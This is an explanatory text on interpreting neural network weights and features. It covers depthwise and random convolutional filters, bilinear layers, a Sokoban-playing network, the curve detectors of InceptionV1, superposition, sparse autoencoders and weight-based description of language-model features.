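A depthwise filter is easy to display and describe, but its shape is little help in working out what the unit detects unless we also know what its input channel detects. A filter with a bright centre responds where its input channel is more active than in the surrounding area. The same filter would pick out an isolated piece of text if the channel detects printed text, or an eye if the channel detects eyes.

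*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* provides evidence that the shapes of depthwise filters are largely interchangeable. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made objects in ImageNet, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on natural things such as animals. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters.

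Shuffling the copied filters across layers before training the rest still gave 86.2% accuracy. Using only the filters from the first three layers, repeated throughout the network, again gave 86.9%. If the shape of a deep filter were specific to animals or vehicles, these changes should have lowered accuracy much more.

In the same test, a ResNet-50 whose 49 convolutional layers all came from the man-made classes kept 92.5% of its accuracy. Smaller ResNets kept considerably less. The comparison with ConvNeXt isn't quite fair, because ConvNeXt could relearn how to mix its channels, while ResNet-50's channel mixing was frozen. The difference is consistent with the view that most of what is specific to a task is in the mixing.

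Depthwise filters show where in its neighbourhood a unit gets its inputs, but not what those inputs are. To find that out, an analyst has to follow the pointwise weights or look at top-activating images.

### Networks with random filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, left all spatial filters (those larger than 1 × 1) at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a wide ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Other networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, lost at least 16 points.

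The networks that did well have pointwise convolutions after their spatial ones. Mixing the outputs of several filters is the same as applying one mixed filter:

α(K₁ * X) + β(K₂ * X) = (αK₁ + βK₂) * X.

For example, neither [1, 2] nor [3, 1] is an edge detector, but adding −0.8 times the first to 0.6 times the second gives [1, −1], which is one. For a single input channel, nine random 3 × 3 filters are normally enough to build any 3 × 3 filter this way.

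In real networks, normalization and ReLUs often come between the two steps, and the equation no longer holds exactly. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore also built networks with a pointwise layer directly after each spatial one. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 variant on ImageNet:

| Spatial filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, without extra mixing | 72.6% |
| Random, without extra mixing | 37.9% |
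| Random, with as many filters as outputs | 61.3% |
| Random, with 8 times as many | 71.3% |
| Random, with 64 times as many | 72.5% |

Units in these networks can still detect specific features even though every individual spatial filter looks like noise. To see what a unit detects, one has to multiply each spatial filter by the pointwise weights that follow and display the sum. This is again the expanded weights method, and it is exact here because there is no ReLU between the spatial filters and the pointwise weights.

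Larger random filters needed more mixing to match learned ones. Training concentrates the weights of large filters near the centre, whereas random filters have equally large weights everywhere. Even after mixing, random 9 × 9 filters were less sharp than learned ones.

These results can be reconciled with those on the eight master key filters, where eight random filters reduced ConvNeXtV2's accuracy to 0.1%. Babaiee and colleagues put the random filters into a finished network, whose other weights had adapted to the original filters. Gavrikov and Keuper trained the other weights around the random filters and used many more than eight. A network can thus work with many kinds of spatial filter, even if training usually arrives at a few familiar shapes. A filter's tidy look is therefore not evidence that the network needs exactly that shape.

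### Bilinear layers

Some designs avoid the problems with ReLUs by using a different non-linear step. A bilinear layer applies two filters to the same input and multiplies the results:

(w · x)(v · x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ.

A unit has no on or off state, so the same formula holds for every input. The weights describe how much each pair of inputs contributes when both are present.

The unit that detects an edge regardless of which side is brighter makes a good test, because its expanded weights cancel in a ReLU network. In a bilinear layer, both filters can be (1, −1), and the output for the pixels a and b is

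(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b².

The weights for the pairs don't cancel. Written as a table, they are

```
      a    b
a     1   -1
b    -1    1
```

One can break such a table down into eigenvectors, patterns that each contribute independently. Here only one has a non-zero contribution, and it is proportional to (1, −1). This pattern is the edge, and squaring makes its sign irrelevant.

The disadvantage is the size of the table, which has a million entries for a unit with 1,000 inputs, although most may be unimportant. Stacking layers also raises the number of inputs multiplied together from two to four, then to eight, so a complete description in terms of pixels soon becomes unmanageable.

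### TetrisCNN

*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed for data from physics experiments. Each input is a grid of atoms whose spins are 1 or −1, and the task is to recognize when the whole system changes from one state to another.

The network has several parallel branches, each with filters of a different shape. A branch applies its filters and a ReLU, mixes the results, and averages them over the grid. Because each spin has only two possible values, one can write any function of the spins under a filter as a sum of their products. For two spins s and t, for instance,

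ReLU(s + t) = 0.5 + 0.5s + 0.5t + 0.5st.

Both sides equal 2 when both spins are 1, and 0 otherwise, so the equation is exact even though it replaces a ReLU. Averaged over the grid, each branch is a weighted sum of quantities that physicists already use, such as the average spin and the average product of neighbouring spins.

During training, a penalty switches off branches the network doesn't need, and this penalty is higher for larger filters. In one experiment, only the branch that processes single spins remained. The network separated the two states with 99.1% accuracy by checking whether the average spin was above or below 0.387. In a second experiment, the network needed three branches and reached 93.5% accuracy.

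Cybiński and colleagues found the coefficients by recording each branch's output and fitting the sum of products to it, rather than reading them from the weights. The small network that turns the branch outputs into an answer is also an ordinary black box, but it has so few inputs that one can plot what it does.

This approach depends on inputs with two values, so it doesn't carry over to photographs. It also works only for small filters, because the number of different products rises from 400 for a 3 × 3 filter to 57,856 for a 4 × 4 filter.

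### A network that plays Sokoban

The most complete reading of deeper filters among these examples comes from a network that nobody designed to be readable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent convolutional network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps some activations from one step to the next.

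The first two convolutional layers have 4 × 4 filters and no non-linear step, so one can combine them exactly with the 3 × 3 filters that follow. The result is a 9 × 9 colour filter that applies directly to the game image (4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and 7 + 3 − 1 = 9). These filters show how the network begins a plan by activating squares leading away from a box and squares leading up to a target.

For the deeper layers, Taufeeque and colleagues first had to label the channels. They looked at the activations of all 96 and found that 20 represent the future path of a box, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. Ten represent the player's path and 29 combine several directions. They could not interpret 21 of the channels.

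These labels made the filters between channels easy to read. A filter from a "right" channel to itself has positive weights that shift the activation by one square, which extends the planned path. Filters between channels for different directions let the path turn, but their weights are smaller, so the path tends to continue straight.

Two tests support this interpretation. In the first, erasing the stored activations of the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 points. In the second test, they multiplied the path-extending filters by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, could then solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

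This network was unusually easy to interpret because each position in its layers corresponds to one square of the game, the squares contain only a few kinds of object, and single channels have clear meanings. A photograph classifier has none of these advantages, but researchers would still work in the same order, first using activations to find out what the channels represent and then reading the weights to see how the network combines them.

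### The two methods compared by architecture

| Design feature | Reading the weights | Collecting top-activating images |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | Decoded filters blend several patterns | Works normally |
| Stride | Exact if copies are spaced correctly | Works normally |
| Batch normalization | Exact after folding, which can reverse a filter's sign | Works if the network isn't in training mode |
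| Layer normalization | The scale varies with the input | Works normally |
| Bottlenecks | Better to skip them with expanded weights | Images may mix unrelated patterns |
| Global average pooling | Class weights are exact, but the last filters show horizontal bands | Rank by average activation |
| Residual connections | Many paths and no single lower filter | Images may reflect earlier blocks |
| Depthwise convolutions | Every filter is visible, but its shape doesn't identify the input | Needed to label the channels |
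| Random spatial filters | Unreadable until combined with the pointwise weights | Works normally |
| Bilinear layers | Exact for pairs of inputs, but the tables are large | Works normally |
| TetrisCNN | Filter shapes limit what a branch can compute, and fitting supplies the coefficients | Less useful than the fitted formula |
| Sokoban network | First layers are exact, and later ones are readable once labelled | Activations on the game grid supply the labels |

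## Testing an interpretation: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

The fifth layer of InceptionV1, mixed3b, has ten units that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The curves have a radius of around 60 pixels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes them as probably the best characterized units in the network. The units make a good test case because a curve is only slightly more complicated than an edge and is easy to draw.

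In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that these units detect curves, four based on images and three on weights. Much of the detailed work concerned a single unit, number 379.

It is fairly easy to show that a curve is present whenever a curve detector is strongly active. It is harder to show that the curve itself causes the activation, rather than something that often appears with curves, and harder still to show that the unit has no second function.

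### From a synthetic curve to ordinary photographs

Feature visualization for the curve detectors always produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety. If a unit responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, the varied images should have included the other pattern. The method also gives some evidence that curves cause the units to activate, because the algorithm adds only what raises the activation.

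The synthetic images have contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve. They also have small lines at right angles to it. The researchers call this effect combing and don't know why it occurs. It may reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes, or be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

Since a synthetic image shows only the extreme, the researchers also recorded unit 379's value before the ReLU across the dataset. The average was about −200, and the value was positive in only 11% of cases. Above zero, higher activations became exponentially rarer. Random samples from different parts of this range looked like this:

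| Value before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, at a slightly wrong angle or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

The images change gradually from good curves to poor ones. Unit 136 of ResNet-50, by contrast, responds to skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

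### Clocks or curves?

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks. One can't tell from the crops alone whether the unit detects clocks or just the curve of the rim.

Attribution to the layer below helps to separate the two. Multiplying each activation in that layer by its weight splits the unit's value before the ReLU into contributions, apart from the bias. Suppose that the layer below had only three units, and that a photograph of a clock produced these numbers:

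| Lower unit detects | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves at the same angle | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Curves at the opposite angle | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Printed digits | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The digit unit is the most active of the three but contributes nothing to the response, which comes from the rim. In a clock detector, one would expect the digits or the hands to contribute too.

The real layer has far more units and many positions, so the researchers used feature visualization to generate an image that activates the lower units in proportion to their contributions. They ignored the signs of the contributions, so the image also shows curves that lowered the value. For unit 379, the images traced the curves in the photographs, which suggests that the clocks were among the photographs because of their rims.

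The split isn't quite exact. InceptionV1's curve detectors are in a branch where a bottleneck comes before the 5 × 5 filters, and combining the two sets of weights ignores the ReLU between them. Clocks may also activate the detectors slightly more than other round objects do, because the marks around a clock's rim are at right angles to it, like the lines in the feature visualizations.

### More than 800 images labelled by hand

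To check the interpretation without being influenced by the activations, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images while the activations were hidden from him. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each activation band, with bands 100 wide. He used four labels:

- **Curve:** a curve at about the right angle crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** the curve has a clear defect, such as being too flat or having a corner in it.
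- **Opposing curve:** the curve is more than 45° off.
- **Unrelated:** the image has no curve.

The labels matched the activations well, and different labels dominated at different activation levels. However, many images that the labeller had marked as unrelated also activated unit 379. Attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these images. The labeller had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The researchers concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves that people miss.

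This conclusion is partly circular. An attribution picture gives the most space to lower units with large weights, and for unit 379 those units mostly detect curves, so the pictures would tend to contain curves even if the photograph only vaguely suggested one. New labels from someone who had seen neither the activations nor the attribution pictures would be better evidence.

The labels are also hard to use for estimating recall, the share of all curves that activate the unit strongly, because strong activations are so rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 crops activate a unit strongly and that 90 of these show curves. If the labeller also marks 1% of the remaining 99,900 crops as curves, the strongly activating crops contain only 8% of all labelled curves, even though all 999 of the other labels could be errors. The researchers gave no figure for recall because of this problem.

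Instead, they multiplied each activation level by its frequency, which gives that level's contribution to the unit's expected (average) activation. For example, if 900 crops have an activation of 0, 90 have 20 and 10 have 300, the activations sum to 1,800 + 3,000 = 4,800. The top ten crops are 1% of the total but contribute 62.5% of the expected activation.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's expected activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. They may be right, but 45% is a lot to attribute to errors and noise, and some of it could come from a weak second function.

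### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

If the ten units detect the same shape at different angles, rotating a photograph should lower one unit's activation and raise the next one's. The researchers tested this with photographs that strongly activated a curve detector. As they rotated a photograph, the unit's activation fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve while the next unit's rose. There is no obvious reason why clock detectors would show this pattern.

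Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves and varied each property separately. The best drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Since the drawings contained no clocks or other objects, the curve itself must have caused these responses. The units also responded to curves in different colours and to filled shapes.

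Tightly curved arcs activated a unit over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, because an arc that turns more is more likely to contain a section at the angle the unit detects. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57° if its radius is 60 pixels and about 115° if its radius is 30. A straight line doesn't turn at all, and the units responded to lines only partially and in a narrow range of angles.

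The units might respond to anything with an edge at a particular angle. To test this, the researchers drew sharp corners and then rounded them in steps. A corner activated a unit when one of its sides lined up with part of the preferred curve, but the activation increased with each step towards a smooth arc.

In the drawings, barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good summary of what such a unit does, but it isn't enough to predict the exact activation.

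Drawn shapes can mislead as well. In the next layer, unit 406 of mixed4a seemed to be a curve detector with strange extra responses at two other angles. But in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it probably detects tilted circles.

### How the weights build a curve

Every test so far has measured responses, while the weights show how the network produces them. Full curve detectors get most of their input from simpler, early curve detectors and from line detectors in the layer below.

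The weights from one early curve detector to unit 379 or a similar unit form a 5 × 5 grid. If both detect curves at the same angle, the positive weights are themselves arranged in a curve. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights in the same places. Here is a simplified version for an arch, where + is a weight of 1, - is a weight of −1 and a dot is a weight of 0:

```
same angle             opposite angle
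.  +  +  +  .          .  -  -  -  .
+  +  .  +  +          -  -  .  -  -
+  .  .  .  +          -  .  .  .  -
.  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .          .  .  .  .  .
```

An arch that activates the same-angle unit by 1 at all nine positions contributes 9. A texture of small circles contains curves at both angles, so it may activate both units by 1 at all nine positions and contribute 9 − 9 = 0. The negative weights thus help distinguish one long curve from many small ones.

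Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, while those in mixed3b don't. Inhibition from the opposite angle may also explain this difference, since it would remove the weak response.

When the two angles are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. The arrangement of weights also rotates from one curve detector to the next. A second function would probably disturb this pattern. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one in the large weights, but they didn't understand the purpose of many small weights.

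This grid comes close to the "intrinsic shape" that Rafegas and Vanrell hoped to find in deeper filters. But researchers can recognize it only after working out, mostly from images, that the lower unit detects a piece of curve.

In the layers before the curve detectors, Gabor filters feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for clearer lines and early curves. At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape that the next unit detects. Later units use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which also fits the interpretation.

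### A network with hand-written weights

If this account is correct, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending with curve detectors. The programmer based the weights on the general design, without training them or copying them from InceptionV1.

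The hand-written network has around 50,000 weights, but most of them are rotated versions of others. Someone who understands one curve detector can get the next by rotating its filter, which cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

*Curve Circuits* compares hand-written curve detectors with the learned ones by showing both the same drawn curves. The hand-written units responded approximately the same way as the learned ones over a range of radii and angles. The hand-written units were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so their design leaves out part of what InceptionV1 does with photographs.

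Images can show that unit 379 responds to curves, but many calculations could produce those responses. The hand-written network shows that one calculation, read from the weights, is enough to produce them. If the researchers had misunderstood an essential step, the hand-written network should have failed at some angles or radii.

Networks with different weights can respond alike, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same calculation. The evidence that it does comes from its own weights. The comparison also can't rule out a rare second function, since a copy without that function would do just as well on drawn curves.

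A circuit for dog heads shows more clearly what images can miss. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing either way. The weights show that, over several layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before a later unit combines them. The unit's top-activating images are also compatible with a simpler design that detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

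A description of weights can also be used to predict the effect of changing them. According to Olah, removing a unit that detects right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals. Top-activating images of that unit don't show which later units depend on it, though they might suggest the same experiment.

Studying the curve detectors in this much detail took the researchers months, though they had expected it to take a week. In 2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

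### Random directions can look meaningful

Reading a unit's weights and collecting its top images both assume that a unit is the right thing to interpret. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned this early on. Write a layer's activations for an image x as a list φ(x). Selecting the top images for unit i means finding the images with the highest

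φ(x) · eᵢ,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 for that unit and 0 for all others. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v. This gives a random direction, a mixture of all the units in the layer.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared single units with random directions in activation space, in a network trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, using images the networks had not been trained on. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. For one random direction in the MNIST network, nearly all the top images were 5s, which share a straight upper stroke and a round lower one.

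A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one unit detects a straight upper stroke and another detects a round lower stroke:

| Digit | Upper stroke unit | Lower stroke unit | 0.6 × upper + 0.8 × lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mixture ranks the 5s first and looks like a detector for that digit, although the network has no such unit. The top images in a random direction may also be close neighbours, like the top sentences for random directions in BERT.

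Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They based this on a few rows of images that they judged by eye, and they did not count how many directions looked meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested AlexNet more systematically and found that single units matched far more labelled concepts than random mixtures of units did.

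The tests of the curve detectors went far beyond looking at top images, but they still can't always distinguish a single unit from a mixture. For example, two curve detectors might have preferred angles 40° apart and bell-shaped responses that each peak at 1 with a standard deviation of 25°. The sum of their responses is about 1.28 at either preferred angle and rises to a single peak of 1.45 halfway between them. In a rotation test, the mixture would therefore look like another curve detector, with a preferred angle that neither unit has.

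### Units with several meanings

Some units clearly detect more than one thing. Unit 55 of mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs or shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that all three share.

Such polysemantic units make weights hard to read. If one unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The weight can't be positive for some of these and negative for others, and it does not show which ones matter.

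Polysemantic units can appear even after a network has separated two features. In mixed4c, one unit clearly detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

The example of two bottleneck units from the previous section works the same way. They compute p = a + c and q = b + c, where a, b and c are unrelated patterns. If only one pattern is present at a time, with strength 1, the activations (p, q) are

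```
a alone    (1, 0)
b alone    (0, 1)
c alone    (1, 1)
```

Two units thus distinguish three patterns. But if a and b appear together, the result is (1, 1), the same as for c. Superposition works well only if few patterns are present at once.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a general version of this rule for a simplified model of classification. When at most k patterns are present at a time, one can recover them from the mixtures if every set of 2k patterns has linearly independent activations. In the example, recovery works for k = 1 because any two of the three directions are independent, but it fails for k = 2.

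They also find that each unit ends up with exactly one meaning if the layer has as many units as there are patterns, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. These results apply to the best possible solution in their model, so they don't show which units of InceptionV1 have a single meaning.

### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b are spread unevenly around the circle of angles, leaving two large gaps. Some units respond to curves at two very different angles and partly fill these gaps. Gorton suspected superposition and used sparse autoencoders to look for curve detectors that no single unit represents.

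A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training rewards it for reproducing x accurately while keeping the features' activations small, so that only a few are active at once. For mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as units and included only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are.

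Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at angles between those the known detectors covered. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves as before and also looked at photographs from ten activation levels, not just the highest.

Unit 359, one of the units that respond to two angles, split mainly into three features. Two of them each detected a curve at one angle, but the third still responded to both. Gorton then trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activations. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the two-angle feature fell and those of the single-angle features rose. This suggests that the two-angle feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. It also means that the features found depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

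Another unit, 376, responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early study and doesn't estimate how often such splits succeed.

It is also difficult to tell automatically whether a feature is interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several vision models. A language model read captions of image patches that activated a feature, described what they had in common, and used this description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

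This score didn't correlate with the usual measures of a good autoencoder, such as how accurately it reproduces activations or how few features are active. Those measures didn't correlate with each other either. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the usual measures and still produce features that people can't interpret, so each new feature needs tests like those for unit 379.

### Superposition also affects the weights

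Finding better features doesn't automatically make the weights between them readable. Suppose that a later unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1) from the two bottleneck units. If only one pattern is present at a time, it is active only for c:

| Pattern | p + q | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 1 |

This is a perfect detector for c, but its expanded weights from a, b and c are 1, 1 and 2, so a and b also appear to excite it. The weights from a and b exist only because the patterns share units. They are interference weights, which have no useful function and sometimes do harm.

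In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's weight matrices together to get about 331 million weights that directly connect interpretable parts, such as input tokens (words or pieces of words), features and predicted tokens.

In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Usually it does little damage, because other parts of the model outweigh it.

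To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions. By this measure, "utions" dropped far down the list of connections from "IN", and "E" rose to second place. For a smaller number of weights, they also measured whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

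The size of a weight was not a reliable guide to its usefulness. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were for Chinese characters, as expected. For one that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from the position in the text, but these were misleading because a second path through the model almost cancelled them.

Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Choosing which weights to remove by their size instead raised the loss much more. Even so, this tiny model couldn't be reduced to a short list of connections. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, and keeping only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret.

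Turner and colleagues studied a language model, so their figures don't apply to InceptionV1, but the underlying problem probably does, since InceptionV1 also stores features in superposition. A weight diagram for one of its dog detectors might show a strong connection from a wheel detector, even though that connection helps the network recognize cars, not dogs. Measuring a weight's effect would help identify such connections, but it requires images, so the interpretation would again depend on a dataset.

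### Reading language-model features without a dataset

One method avoids a dataset at the interpretation stage. WeightLens, which *Circuit Insights* introduced in 2025, describes features of a language model using weights and a simple check:

1. Find the input tokens with unusually large weights to the feature.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large weights to it, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
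3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep only those that activate the feature.

The third step removes many misleading connections. It also filters out features that depend on context, since a single token can't activate them reliably. WeightLens produced descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama.

WeightLens descriptions specified inputs that activate a feature about as well as, or better than, descriptions based on strongly activating text. But the features also responded more often to things that the WeightLens descriptions left out. A short list of large weights has the same weakness in an image classifier.

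WeightLens needs a transcoder, a separate network that approximates one layer of the language model with many features, few of which are active at once. The transcoder is trained on the model's activations over a large amount of text, so WeightLens depends on a dataset to find features, even though it doesn't need one to describe them.

Language models also have the advantage that their inputs are tokens, which people can read, so a large weight from a token already has a label. In an image classifier, only the first layer's weights apply to something as easy to display. For a deeper unit, the closest equivalent to WeightLens's third step is to draw the pattern the weights suggest and run it through the network, as the researchers did with arcs for unit 379.
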